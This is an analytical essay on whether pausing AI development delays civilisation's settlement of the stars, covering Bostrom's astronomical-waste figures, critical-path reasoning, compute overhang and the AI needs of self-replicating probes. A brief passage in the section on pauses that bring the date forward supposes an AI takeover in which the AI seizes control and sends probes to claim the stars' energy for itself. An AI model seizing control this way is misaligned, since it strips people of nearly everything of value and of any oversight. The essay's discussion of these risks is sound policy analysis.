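# Whether Slowing AI Development Delays the Start of Cosmic Expansion

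## The argument that delay wastes the stars, and where AI enters it

Cosmic expansion is the spread of Earth-originating civilisation, or of its machines, to other stars and galaxies. (Astronomers use the same term for the stretching of space itself.) Longtermists, who hold that the effects of present actions on the far future carry great moral weight, have argued for more than twenty years about how much it matters when this spread begins, because stars burn whether or not anyone uses their light. They call the value lost in the meantime astronomical waste.

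People raise this idea as an objection to slowing AI. They argue that if governments halt AI development for ten years, advanced AI will arrive ten years late, settlement of the stars will start ten years late, and ten years of starlight will go unused. The assumption that a delay in AI delays settlement by the same amount usually passes without comment. Whether it holds depends on what else has to happen before a civilisation can launch anything, how long that takes, and what people choose to do once they are able to go.

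### Bostrom's calculation

The numbers come from a short paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom in the journal *Utilitas* (Bostrom 2003). He first mentions an estimate based on the growth of entropy (roughly, the rate at which usable energy becomes unusable). By this estimate, 10⁴⁶ or more potential human lives are lost for every century in which nobody colonises our supercluster, the cluster of galaxy clusters that includes the Milky Way. He sets that figure aside because it assumes that a civilisation could put all the lost energy to good use, and no known technology comes close to doing that.

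His own estimate starts with the Virgo Supercluster's stars, which number about 10¹³. A planet-sized computer powered by a single star and built with advanced molecular nanotechnology (machinery that assembles things at the scale of molecules) could perform some 10⁴² operations per second, so the whole supercluster could manage 10⁵⁵. A human brain performs perhaps 10¹⁷ operations per second, and simulating enough of its surroundings to make experience feel normal adds little to that. The supercluster could therefore run 10³⁸ simulated people at a time. If each of them lives for about a century, a century of delay loses 10³⁸ potential lives. A century has a little over three billion seconds, so the loss is roughly 10²⁹ potential lives per second.

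Many readers will balk at counting simulated people, so Bostrom gives a second estimate using only biological humans. If an average star could sustain 10¹⁰ of them, the supercluster would have room for 10²³, and each second of delay would lose more than 10¹³ (ten trillion) potential lives. The two estimates differ by a factor of 10¹⁶, but Bostrom doesn't think this matters, because his argument needs only that the numbers be huge.

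The argument also needs some ethical assumptions. The lives in question must be worth living, which he regards as a weak assumption about any civilisation able to travel between galaxies. Value must add up across people, so that one happy life does not count for less because many others exist, and it must not shrink merely because it lies in the future. He thinks the last two conditions can be relaxed a little. A view that also values diversity, or that somewhat discounts later goods, can still support the same conclusion as long as a significant part of what it values adds up in the required way.

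Although this argument seems to favor developing technology as fast as possible, Bostrom concludes that reducing existential risk matters far more than speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, while people today could cause or prevent a delay of only years or decades. An existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential, would forfeit nearly everything. He estimates that reducing existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years. A figure of this size follows if the stars remain useful for a billion years at a roughly even rate, because each year of delay then loses a billionth of the total, and losing one percent takes 10 million years.

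On Bostrom's premises, an AI pause that lowered the risk of extinction by just a hundredth of a percentage point would therefore justify 100,000 years of waiting. Anyone who accepts those premises and thinks a pause would make AI appreciably safer has little need to ask whether it delays the start of expansion. The question matters more to people who doubt the safety benefit or think a pause might do harm. They see no benefit to offset the lost starlight, so they need to know whether a pause would actually cause that loss.

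*Astronomical waste*, an entry in the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki, notes that writers often use the phrase for the value lost if cosmic expansion fails or goes wrong, although Bostrom coined it for the value lost when expansion is delayed. The loss from delay is far smaller, and the entry estimates it at no more than about one part in ten billion of the total for each year. An AI pause that only postpones expansion causes only this loss, which is what "astronomical waste" properly means.

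### The added premise

Bostrom's paper has little to do with AI. He briefly mentions a technological "singularity" as one way people now alive might survive long enough to see the stars settled. His claim about speed concerns technology in general and "its enabling factors, such as economic productivity". He writes that advancing these just enough to bring colonisation forward by one second would gain 10²⁹ lives. The claim is safe in this form because it assumes the earlier date. It is also plausible that speeding up *all* technology would bring the date forward, since whichever technology was holding colonisation back would advance faster too.

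An AI pause slows one technology. To get from Bostrom's paper to the conclusion that a pause wastes the stars, one needs three claims:

1. Every year by which expansion starts later loses a very large amount of value.
2. A pause makes advanced AI arrive some number of years later than it otherwise would.
3. Expansion then starts later by the same number of years.

Bostrom's 2003 paper supplies the first premise. The second is nearly true by definition, although the delay a pause causes can be longer or shorter than the pause itself. The third is, in effect, that progress in AI determines when expansion starts, and nothing in the paper supports it.

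A natural measure of the third claim is the pass-through, which is the delay that late AI causes in the start of expansion, divided by the length of the AI delay. If a ten-year delay in AI makes expansion start ten years late, the pass-through is 1. If it makes expansion start three years late, the pass-through is 0.3. If an unrelated obstacle would have held up the launch for those ten years anyway, the pass-through is 0. It can also exceed 1 if the delay in AI causes further delays.

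On the biological estimate, a one-year delay to expansion means about 10²¹ fewer lives. A ten-year delay to AI would then mean 10²² fewer lives if it delayed expansion by the full ten years (a pass-through of 1), and 3 × 10²¹ fewer if it delayed expansion by three years (a pass-through of 0.3). If it didn't delay expansion at all (a pass-through of 0), no lives would be lost, however many stars could be settled.

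### Which date

"The start of expansion" could refer to several events, and AI may not affect them all in the same way. Bostrom's milestone, the colonisation of the supercluster, is the hardest to use because the supercluster is more than a hundred million light years across, and even ships travelling close to the speed of light would need tens of millions of years to fill it. An AI pause this century can shift only the beginning of that process.

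A self-sustaining settlement off Earth, such as one on Mars, has little bearing on astronomical waste, though it is the milestone that gets the most public attention. The Sun is one of the 10¹³ stars in Bostrom's estimate, and a Martian town would use almost none of the Sun's output. Such a town also isn't clearly a step toward settling other stars, since machines built on Earth or in orbit could leave for them without anyone having lived on Mars.

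Voyager 1, which NASA launched in 1977, is arguably the first interstellar probe. It left the Sun's protective bubble of charged particles and entered interstellar space in 2012. At its present speed it would take more than 70,000 years to cover the distance to the nearest star, and it could do nothing on arrival. A much faster craft that flew past another star and sent back photographs would be a scientific triumph, but the star's energy would still go unused.

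A probe that can settle stops at its destination and uses local material to build solar collectors, factories and whatever else its makers intended, very likely including more probes. A probe that can copy itself is called a self-replicating probe. Once the first settling probe has arrived and begun work, the process no longer depends on Earth and would continue even if people on Earth lost interest or the means to support it.

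Mass launches to other galaxies come last. In terms of value, they are the strongest candidate for the real beginning, because the Milky Way contains only a few percent of the supercluster's stars. They require everything a settling probe requires, plus much more energy. They might also leave from another star that an earlier probe had settled.

The start date is the date of the first launch of probes able to settle other star systems. This launch is the earliest event that puts distant resources on course to be used, and every later stage needs the same ability. If probes and their descendants travel at a given speed and the first of them leaves a year late, they reach every star on their route a year late, including those in far galaxies. This may not hold if civilisation launches one settling probe early and then waits a thousand years before sending the fleets, because a small delay to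 the first probe might not delay the fleets. It may also not hold if civilisation deliberately postpones even the first launch, as in proposals for a long reflection, a period for working out what to value before doing anything irreversible.

### What counts as a pause

People use "AI pause" for at least three policies: a cap on training more capable systems, a hold on deploying existing systems, and a broad halt to AI research. These policies differ in how much useful work they allow to continue, and any progress towards launching cosmic expansion during a pause would have to come from that work.

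In late July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines "pacing" as moderating the time at which developers in a given jurisdiction produce AIs above a specified capability. Such a cap stops developers from building systems above the set level but leaves existing ones in use. An engineer who uses one to design a fusion reactor or a light sail can continue, but the tool will no longer improve.

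A hold on deployment doesn't restrict training, but developers wait before releasing the finished system widely. Bostrom now leans towards something of this kind. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) divides the time before an AI system is launched into the period until artificial general intelligence (AGI) is technically ready to deploy and any deliberate pause after that. He expects safety work to go fastest at the start of the pause, when researchers can examine the actual system and use its help. Progress might be very rapid for weeks or months, stay fast for about a year, and then slow down. In many of his scenarios, the best pause therefore lasts some months or a few years. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", but warns that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

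The "swift" half of the slogan applies in several scenarios where it is better to hurry towards AGI, so that the productive part of the pause starts sooner. In one of them, AGI would by default be five years away, but the best time to launch it is after 1.3 years. A plan that includes a pause can therefore bring advanced AI forward, in which case it would not delay cosmic expansion.

Bostrom reaches these results by asking what would be best for people now alive. His simplest timing model makes this plain. People today face a yearly death rate *m*₀ of 1/40. After a successful launch the rate falls to *m*₁, or 1/1,400, about that of healthy twenty-year-olds in rich countries. An immediate launch carries a probability *p*₀ of killing everyone, and safety work shrinks that probability at a continuous rate *r*. The wait that gives living people the most expected years of life is

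*t*\* = (1/*r*) × ln[ *p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁) ],

or zero when the expression in square brackets is 1 or less. If the initial risk is 50% and safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, the best wait is 9.4 years. At an initial risk of 20% it is about eight months.

That formula leaves out the stars and future generations, and adding them changes the answer drastically. After 9.4 years the risk in the first example is still about 19%, and one more year of safety work would cut it by nearly two percentage points. By the 2003 paper's estimate, that reduction is worth more than 18 million years of delay. Bostrom cites that paper as showing that very long delays can be best from an impersonal standpoint, one that also counts people who may never exist. In a note heading the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he explains that he had planned to analyse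 timing from that standpoint too, but put it off to future work that "might never get done". His case for haste therefore rests on the deaths of living people and does not support hurrying to avoid astronomical waste.

The most extreme way to slow AI is a broad halt. Bostrom's example is a global ban proposed by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two writers who think superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone. It would cover advanced AI, the computing infrastructure behind it and research into better algorithms. The ban would have no end date, although Bostrom reads them as wanting superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay. He thinks a milder deal might be possible between the United States and China, in which both suspend large training runs for a fixed period while inspectors check that the biggest AI centres stand idle. Chips and algorithms could go on improving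 under this deal. Bostrom lists this among the dangers of a pause, since the stored-up progress might come out in a burst when the pause ends. The same burst would shorten the delay to cosmic expansion, because AI would recover some of the lost time. A ban on algorithm research and computing infrastructure would let much less progress build up. Bostrom also fears that a temporary moratorium could harden into a permanent one. If star travel turned out to need advanced AI, the expansion would then never happen, a far larger loss than astronomical waste in the proper sense.

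Actual legislation can span more than one of these categories. On 19 November 2026 three members of the US House of Representatives, Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, published an outline of the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act. It includes "targeted emergency authority to stop dangerous models", according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from Jacobs's office. A discussion draft followed within about two weeks. According to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, the draft would let CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, make companies set and keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the inputs used to develop frontier models. It would also let the centre demand a given level of human oversight, which they think amounts to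 a power to ban fully automated AI research.

Those provisions belong with the cap on training, but the draft also contains a hold on deployment. Government evaluators would test models before release and before a company used them internally, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that looked unacceptably dangerous. The internal test could matter a good deal for when expansion starts, because without such a rule a developer barred from selling a system could still use it for science in its own laboratories. The draft would not halt all AI research. Most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months, though the emergency power to halt a model would apply almost at once.

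An American law binds American developers, so a slowdown in the United States might not slow AI progress worldwide by as much. Lifland and colleagues expect some spillover, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from and less worth stealing. Slowing progress also causes less delay than stopping it for the same period. If regulators halved the rate of AI progress for ten years and it then returned to its old pace, AI would stay five years behind where it would otherwise have been. The delay to multiply by the pass-through is therefore five years, rather than the ten years the policy lasted.

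## When a delay in one step delays the last step

Builders have a standard method for working out whether one late job will delay a whole project. They list the jobs, note which must finish before others can begin, and add up the time along every route from the first job to the last. The longest route, called the critical path, determines the earliest date the project can end. *A Counterexample to the Forward Recursion in Fuzzy Critical Path Analysis* (2016) gives a formal definition. If a job on the critical path runs a week late, the project does too, but jobs off the path have slack, the time they can slip without delaying the finish.

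This method is an odd fit for settling the stars, since nobody can list the steps involved, let alone say how long each would take. It is still useful here because it separates delays that postpone the last step from delays that don't, which are easy to confuse.

### One step after another

Suppose that only advanced AI can do the research behind the probes, and that nobody can build the necessary factories and power supply until that research is complete. Then

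start date = AI date + years of research + years of construction.

If AI arrives in 2035, research then takes ten years and construction takes another 31, the probes leave in 2076. (The 31 years is a published estimate for building a Dyson swarm, a large collection of solar collectors orbiting a star. The other figures are illustrative.) If a pause delays AI until 2045, research and construction each begin ten years late and the probes leave in 2086. The ten-year pause delays the launch by ten years, so the pass-through is 1.

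Each year of pause delays the launch by one year, however long the later steps take. If construction took 3,100 years, the ten-year pause would move the launch from 5145 to 5155.

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* presents a scenario, as a recommendation and not a forecast, in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence by ten years, from 2030 to 2040. According to the summary in *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), the two countries reach a deal in 2029, stop frontier development in 2035, when AI has reached the level of top human experts, and restart it in 2040. Development therefore stops for five years, although superintelligence comes ten years late. The "AI date" in the sum above has to be the date when the AI that the research needs becomes available. If expert-level systems are good enough to design a probe, the research can begin in 2035, and the stop from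 2035 to 2040 doesn't delay it.

### A condition with its own timetable

Now suppose that the launch also requires something that has nothing to do with AI and will not be in place until 2150. The start date is then the later of two dates:

start date = max(AI date + research + construction, 2150).

Without the pause, the probes are ready in 2076 and wait 74 years to launch in 2150. The pause makes them ready in 2086 instead, which shortens the wait to 64 years and leaves the launch date unchanged. The pass-through is 0 for this pause and for any AI delay of up to 74 years. A delay of 100 years would push the launch to 2176, which is 26 years late, so its pass-through would be 0.26.

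Likewise, if the other condition is what holds up the launch, speeding up AI does not make the launch earlier. In Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), the philosopher Toby Ord makes a similar remark about progress in general, that domains that lag behind hold back the ones that have moved ahead.

If star travel needs centuries of engineering, and that engineering begins when advanced AI arrives, a ten-year pause in AI development delays star travel by ten years. People who think a pause would cause no delay often argue that ten years can hardly matter next to centuries, but the length of the engineering doesn't show that it would start on the same date with or without a pause. A driver who sets out ten minutes late on a twelve-hour journey still arrives ten minutes late. A train passenger who reaches the station ten minutes late, but with an hour to spare, arrives on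 time because the train leaves at a fixed time.

### Which clocks wait for AI

The effect of slowing AI therefore depends on whether the time needed for each other condition starts before advanced AI arrives or only afterwards. Engineering, energy, coordination between governments and deliberate restraint could each start before or after, depending on details that people seldom specify.

| Condition | Clock starts before AI | Clock starts after AI | Clock runs regardless of AI |
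|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | Human engineers work on sails, reactors and robots | AI designs a probe that can copy itself | A 50-year endurance test is already under way |
| Energy | Power supply grows with the ordinary economy | Factories that need AI build collectors in space | No obvious example |
| Coordination | Governments negotiate over the stars now | Governments negotiate once AI makes a launch look near | A treaty permits launches from a set year |
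| Restraint | A fixed period of reflection begins now | Reflection begins once AI has made civilisation secure | Everyone agrees to wait until a set year |

If a waiting period starts only after AI arrives and its condition is on the critical path, delaying AI delays expansion by the same amount, a pass-through of 1. If the waiting period runs regardless of AI, the pass-through is 0 as long as there is slack. There are few good examples of this second kind, and most of those in the table depend on someone having picked a calendar date.

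The timing of coordination and restraint often depends on technology, but these are the easiest steps to mistake for independent ones because they are political rather than technical. The Outer Space Treaty, which bars states from claiming the Moon, dates from 1967, only two years before anyone walked on it. If governments take 60 years to divide up the galaxy and begin only when AI brings it within reach, a ten-year delay in AI delays their agreement by ten years. A thousand-year reflection that begins when secure, advanced AI arrives would also end ten years later.

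Work that starts before AI is harder to classify, because AI may speed it up. Suppose that in 2035 the probes still need a hundred years of research at the human pace, and that advanced AI would do it ten times as fast, which gives the ten years in the example. During a pause from 2035 to 2045, human researchers get through ten of the hundred years. AI then needs nine years for the rest, and the launch comes in 2085. The pass-through is 0.9. More generally, if work goes at speed *v* without advanced AI and at speed *w* with it, then

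pass-through = 1 − *v*/*w*,

provided some of the work is still left when the AI arrives. If AI makes no difference to the speed, the pass-through is 0. If nothing at all can happen without it, the pass-through is 1, as in the first example.

### When nobody knows which step is holding things up

Nobody knows whether a condition such as the one in the example will be met by 2050, by 2150 or not at all. Finding the longest path by using only a best guess for each step can therefore be badly misleading. Suppose the best guess for the independent condition is 2150, with a 20% chance that it will be met before 2076. If we use only the best guess, a ten-year pause causes no delay. But the average delay is at least two years, because there is a 20% chance that AI is the last step to finish, in which case the pause causes the full ten-year delay.

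The expected fraction of a short AI delay that carries through to the start of expansion is roughly the probability that AI is on the critical path. If that probability is 30%, a ten-year pause delays expansion by about three years on average. The true figure is slightly higher, because a pause uses up slack and may put AI on the critical path when it wasn't there before. If there is a further 10% chance that the other condition will be met between 2076 and 2086, with every date equally likely, the average delay in those cases is five years, which adds half a year to the overall average.

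*Unbiased estimates for gradients of stochastic network performance measures* (2012) notes that when the length of each job is random, working out the expected finishing date by algebra is usually very difficult or impossible, even for a small network. Planners use simulation instead, but a simulation of star travel would need a probability for every step, and these would be guesses.

Data from real projects offer a weak reason to think that any given step has slack. *Activity networks determine project performance* (2022) examines schedules from 77 construction projects, with between 100 and 16,000 activities each, and finds that schedules with more activities had a smaller share of them on the critical path, the longest route. If settling the stars takes an enormous number of steps, most of them probably have slack. But AI is more likely than most steps to be on the critical path, because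 on most accounts a great many other steps would come after it and depend on it.

The expected pass-through would be exactly zero only if something else were certain to hold up the launch for longer than the pause, and nobody can be certain of that. Even a one-in-a-thousand chance that AI is on the critical path means that a ten-year pause causes an expected delay of about three and a half days. On Bostrom's 2003 estimate for biological humans, a delay of that length loses some 10¹⁹ lives. Anyone who takes such numbers at face value therefore can't dismiss the loss by showing that the pass-through is *probably* zero. They can say only that the loss is much smaller than the objection to a pause supposes, and then weigh it against the pause's other effects.

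### How much lost time comes back

People keep working during an AI pause, and some of what they do will shorten the later steps. Economic growth is the most obvious example. An economy that grows by 3% a year is 1.34 times as large after ten years. If advanced AI later makes output double every year, the economy would grow by the same factor in 0.43 years, or about five months. Ten years of ordinary growth therefore bring the launch forward by about five months, so a ten-year pause still delays it by more than nine and a half years.

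The faster the economy grows once AI arrives, the less time the growth during the pause saves. Growth of 6% a year during the pause, perhaps because businesses are still learning to use the AI they already have, would save ten months. If output after the pause doubled only every ten years, growth of 3% a year during the pause would save more than four years. But people who worry that a pause wastes stars we could have used usually expect AI to speed up growth enormously, and if they are right, ordinary growth during the pause makes up almost none of the delay.

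Better chips could make up more of the lost time. The burst of progress that Bostrom fears after a pause would come partly from what *Pause For Thought* calls a compute overhang, the extra computing power developers would have because chips kept improving during the pause.

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, works out how much time this could recover. The model covers the stretch between an AI that fully automates software engineering and one that beats top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. A lab at full speed covers it in 18 months, a figure Gan takes from the AI Futures Project. The lab's computing power doubles every six months whether or not it is doing research, and four times the computing power makes research twice as fast. If the lab stops for a year at the outset, it restarts with four times as much computing power as it had and finishes 5.2 months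 late instead of 12. For a stretch of length *T* and a pause of length *d* at its start, the delay at the end is

(1/*γ*) × ln[ 1 + (e^(*γd*) − 1) × e^(−*γT*) ],

where *γ* is the rate at which research capacity grows (in this case it doubles every year).

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan applies the same idea to a rival that breaks a pause in secret. At the start of the pause, a rival six months behind would need 12 months to catch up with the leader. Two years later, it would need only 5.74 months, because its computing power would have kept growing.

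Long pauses cause much longer delays. A lab with 18 months of work left can make up at most 18 months, however many chips it has accumulated. By Gan's formula, a ten-year pause at that point makes the lab finish eight and a half years late, even though its computing power grows about a millionfold during the pause. An earlier pause leaves more work for the extra chips to speed up. If a ten-year pause begins nine years before advanced AI would have arrived, the formula gives a delay of only 19 months. This calculation applies the formula far outside the period it was built for, but it shows how much the delay could depend on when a pause starts, provided labs keep getting more chips.

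Graphics processors may not keep improving at the same rate during a pause in AI development. AI is one of their main markets, as *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies* points out, so a ban on better AI would remove much of the reason to improve them. Investors and researchers might also leave the field, and the researchers would be slow to return. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* adds that developers learn from each training run how to do the next, larger one, and that revenue from AI pays for more AI. A pause interrupts both. The post compares two simple models, one in which progress jumps back to its old curve after a pause and one in which it resumes at the old rate, so the lost time is never made up. It places the truth "somewhere in the middle".

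History gives some support to the gloomier model. *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies* reports a search of several hundred graphs of technical progress for cases in which an outside event stopped a technology and progress later caught up with its earlier trend. It found no good example. The nearest was the land speed record, which stalled when war began in 1939. Engineers went on developing jet engines for military aircraft, and in 1963 someone put one in a car and broke the record. Two years of very rapid progress followed, though speeds never quite returned to the old trend. However, probably few of the technologies in those graphs had been banned and then fully allowed again, so the search may have included only a few real tests.

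The terms of a pause also affect what is left when it ends. *AI 2040* lets computing power grow while holding back algorithms, which would leave a large stock of chips. But *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes a safeguard under which, if the deal broke down, each side could destroy the computing power the other had built since the deal. A pause that ended that way would leave no stockpile. The simplest pause that Lifland and colleagues propose would require companies to use all their computing power to serve existing models to customers. They regard it as a weakness that companies could prepare training data in advance and keep making their models cheaper to run, since both activities would shorten the delay to the start of cosmic expansion.

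Some of the customers would be scientists and engineers, and their accumulated research may recover more time than either growth or chips. In the example above, unaided human researchers worked at a tenth of the speed of advanced AI and recovered one year out of ten. If existing AI let them work three times as fast, they would recover three years. With three years recovered through research, 18 months through chips and ten months through growth at 6%, a ten-year pause causes a delay of a little under five years. Without the chips or existing AI, and with growth at 3%, the delay is about eight and a half years. These estimates are rough, and they depend most on how fast research goes with existing AI.

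Davidson and Houlden, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, think it about 60% likely that AI improving its own software would produce more than three years of progress in less than one year, and about 20% likely that it would produce more than ten. Such an intelligence explosion would recover time lost to a pause only if the pause made it larger or faster, for instance by leaving it more chips to run on. Otherwise, the same explosion would have happened earlier without the pause.

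### Pauses that outlast their purpose

After the Fukushima accident in March 2011, Germany shut its oldest nuclear reactors for a planned three months. They never restarted, and the country closed its last reactors in 2023. Some moratoriums do end. In 2014 the United States stopped funding certain experiments that make viruses more dangerous, and it resumed in 2017. But *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies* gives reasons to expect a temporary ban to last. The coalition that won the ban is usually still there when the ban comes up for renewal, while the industry that opposed it has lost money and influence. Even when a ban ends, some of its restrictions tend to stay. Biologists suspended experiments with recombinant DNA (DNA spliced together from different organisms) in 1974 and replaced the suspension a year later with strict guidelines, and the rules are still tighter than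 they were before 1974.

A small chance that a pause lasts much longer than planned can add more to the expected delay than the planned length does. If a ten-year pause has a 10% chance of lasting a century, its expected length is 19 years, 10 of which come from that chance. A permanent ban on advanced AI would cause a far longer delay, even if star travel doesn't require it. If a launch were possible without advanced AI, but not until 2300, it would happen 224 years later than the 2076 launch. Christiano (2013), in *How useful is “Progress”?*, argues that faster progress changes when humanity arrives and not where it is going. An ordinary pause also changes only the timing, but a permanent ban on a technology that star travel requires would prevent expansion altogether.

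A pause might also end too soon. Gan models a deal between two countries that monitor each other for cheating. As computing power grows, a country that cheats needs less time to reach the frontier, so both sides need more and more monitoring, until it costs more than the deal is worth to them. In the main example, this happens after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the deal to 31.8 months, still well short of the five-year stop in *AI 2040*. These figures come from assumed payoffs and are not forecasts, but they show that a pause between rivals might collapse long before it could become permanent. AI would then arrive earlier than planned, and the start of cosmic expansion would be delayed less.

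If a pause runs too long, AI arrives later than intended, and the pass-through applies to the longer delay. Wider stagnation, by contrast, can raise the pass-through itself above 1. Suppose a ten-year pause leaves behind regulations and habits that permanently slow all research and construction by a fifth. AI arrives in 2045, and the remaining 41 years of work take a little over 51. The probes leave in 2096, 20 years late, so the pass-through is 2. Unlike in the earlier cases, the length of the later steps matters here, because the slowdown adds more time to longer steps.

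Lasting damage to the growth of computing power would have a similar effect on AI itself. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, study the length of software tasks that AI agents can complete, measured by how long the tasks take a person. In their model, halving the growth rate of computing power also halves the growth rate of that task length. They tested one part of the model on two families of language models, each with the same algorithms at several sizes, and found roughly the pattern they expected, though they call the evidence limited.

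If OpenAI's computing power grows as the company projects, with growth slowing from about 2028, the model predicts that AI able to complete month-long tasks half the time will arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. AI that completes them 80% of the time arrives seven years later than the old trend implies. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them has to happen at the slower rate. A pause that permanently weakened investment in chips would therefore delay very advanced AI by more than the length of the pause. The model assumes that computing power limits progress, which rules out explosive progress driven by software alone, so it would overstate the delay if such progress occurred.

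### When a pause brings the date forward

A pause can also prevent something that would have delayed expansion by much longer. In the AI Futures Project's worked example, a full-speed race from automated coding to expert-beating AI carries a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover, and careful regulation lowers this to about 40%. Gan represents the regulation as a year's pause for safety research and sets the productivity of that research to produce this reduction, so the reduction is an assumption. Many people would also start from a lower risk than 75%. Gan cites a group of forecasters who put the chance of an AI takeover by 2100 at 25%, and surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5 to 10%.

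An AI takeover might not delay the launch. An AI that had seized control might send probes as soon as it could to capture the stars' energy for itself. Because those probes would be machines from Earth, expansion would begin on time or early, although people would lose nearly everything of value. An argument about timing alone therefore has to rest on a disaster from which civilisation recovers, such as an AI-caused war or economic collapse that sets industry back by generations.

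Suppose such a collapse would set expansion back by 200 years. A ten-year pause with a pass-through of 1 delays expansion by ten years. If the pause also makes the collapse five percentage points less likely, the expected launch date stays the same, since 5% of 200 years is ten years. With a pass-through of 0.3, the delay is three years, and a reduction of 1.5 percentage points is enough to offset it. In either case, a larger reduction makes the expected launch earlier.

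A pause could also make a catastrophe more likely. In Gan's model, if safety research achieves nothing, capping the share of computing power used for capability research raises the risk by 5.4 percentage points, because the lab spends longer with dangerous systems in use. If a ten-year pause raised the chance of the 200-year collapse by that much, it would delay the expected launch by almost 21 years.

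## Whether the technology of star travel depends on advanced AI

In the running example, AI arrives in 2035 and spends ten years on research before anyone can start building. Engineers may need AI for that research, to design the probe. The probe may also need a capable AI on board, since nobody on Earth can steer it from light years away. A pause affects these two needs differently, because software can be sent to the probe by radio after launch, but the probe can't leave without an engine.

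### What a settling probe has to do

In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) set out to show that a civilisation able to reach nearby stars could also reach distant galaxies. They considered only machines that known physics allows and that future engineers could plausibly build. Their probe consists of a replicator, which copies itself on arrival, and a rocket that slows it down. The table lists the jobs the probe must do, with a judgement about AI's role in each.

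| Job | Possible method | AI on board | AI in the laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a useful fraction of light speed | Coilguns or lasers that stay behind | No | Helpful |
| Survive dust | Shields, or many spare probes | No | Not essential |
| Survive radiation | Hardened electronics and self-repair | A little, for repairs | Helpful |
| Slow down | Rockets or magnetic sails | No more than an autopilot | Perhaps decisive |
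| Land | Sensors, legs and drills | Yes | Helpful |
| Copy itself and build industry | A small factory, or something like a seed | Yes, and this job demands the most | Perhaps decisive |

Protecting probes from dust, for example, may not take brilliant research, though it looks as if it would. At 99% of the speed of light, a speck weighing about 1.5 billionths of a gram hits with the energy of a grenade. Armstrong and Sandberg mention possible shields but don't rely on them. They propose folding each probe so that only one square centimetre faces the dust, and sending 40 probes to each galaxy so that at least one should arrive. At 80% of light speed or less, two probes per galaxy are enough.

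Advanced AI makes the radiation problem slightly worse, since a large on-board computer is one more delicate thing to protect. *Artificial Intelligence for Interstellar Travel* (Hein and Baxter, 2018) lists the shielding of the AI itself among the neglected questions in the field.

Slowing down is harder. A launcher can stay at home, but the probe must carry its brakes, and a rocket's fuel has to slow the rest of the fuel as well as the payload. For a rocket that sheds a speed *s* (as a fraction of light speed),

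launch mass ÷ arrival mass = exp[ artanh(*s*) / *u* ],

where *u* measures how much push the rocket gets from each kilogram of fuel. For the fission rocket in *Eternity in six hours*, *u* is about 0.04. Stopping a 30-gram replicator from half the speed of light then takes a probe of about 31 tonnes. A fusion rocket stopping from 80% of light speed would weigh about 14 tonnes, and an antimatter rocket stopping from 99% only about 3 kilograms. Nobody has built a rocket that performs like any of these.

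The fission figure is sensitive to the rocket's assumed efficiency. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that the rocket extracts 90% of the theoretical energy in its fuel, which they admit is somewhat arbitrary, and they say that current reactor designs could extract more than 50%. At 50%, the same equation gives a probe of about 3,500 tonnes. A magnetic sail, which would brake against the target galaxy's magnetic field, might eliminate the need for most of the fuel, but they leave it out to be conservative. A great deal of extra research might produce better engines and sails, so AI could plausibly make a bigger difference to propulsion than to the probe's onboard intelligence.

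### How clever the probe has to be

Robert Freitas published the first design for a self-replicating probe in 1980. The probe would carry a factory that would land, mine local material and grow to full size before building the next probe. Armstrong and Sandberg put the replicator at 500 tonnes, which they treat as an upper limit, while *Self-replicating probes are imminent* (Ellery, 2022) gives 450. It would run on fusion and take 500 years to make a copy, largely because it would collect its fuel slowly. It would need only "basic AI". Apart from that requirement, Armstrong and Sandberg regard the design's assumptions as extraordinarily conservative.

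"Eternity in Six Hours" bases its own replicator, which weighs 30 grams including the AI and manipulator arms, on a comparison with living things. An acorn weighs about a gram and builds a large solar-powered structure that makes more acorns. A replicator on an asteroid would face harsher conditions than an acorn, but it could use lasers, instruments and a detailed knowledge of chemistry. The acorn proves only that physics allows such a replicator. The difficulty is building one rather than storing its instructions, since a few grams of material as dense in information as DNA could hold all the blueprints and software.

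Star travel may be possible without AI in the ordinary sense. Armstrong and Sandberg expect self-replicators and AI to become available "over the next few millennia, one way or another", and the ways they list include reprogrammed cells and modified animal brains. A ban on training large AI models wouldn't obviously affect either.

Ellery is far more optimistic about timing. His group has 3D-printed electric motors, and he has identified a way to print circuits for neural networks from similar materials, which he expects to find in every star system. He thinks a probe would need a few years at most to copy itself. But printing a motor is much easier than building a machine that makes all its own parts. Ellery's main purpose is also to argue that aliens don't exist, since their probes would otherwise be here, and that argument works even if "imminent" means several centuries.

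He also considers full autonomy essential, with enough intelligence on board to plan, learn and form hypotheses. Yet he would tightly restrict that intelligence, partly by storing its programs in a form it can't rewrite. Old-fashioned software may suit some of the work better. He notes that a neural network that has learned to move a robot arm on Earth needs complete retraining for zero gravity, while an explicit control program needs only small adjustments.

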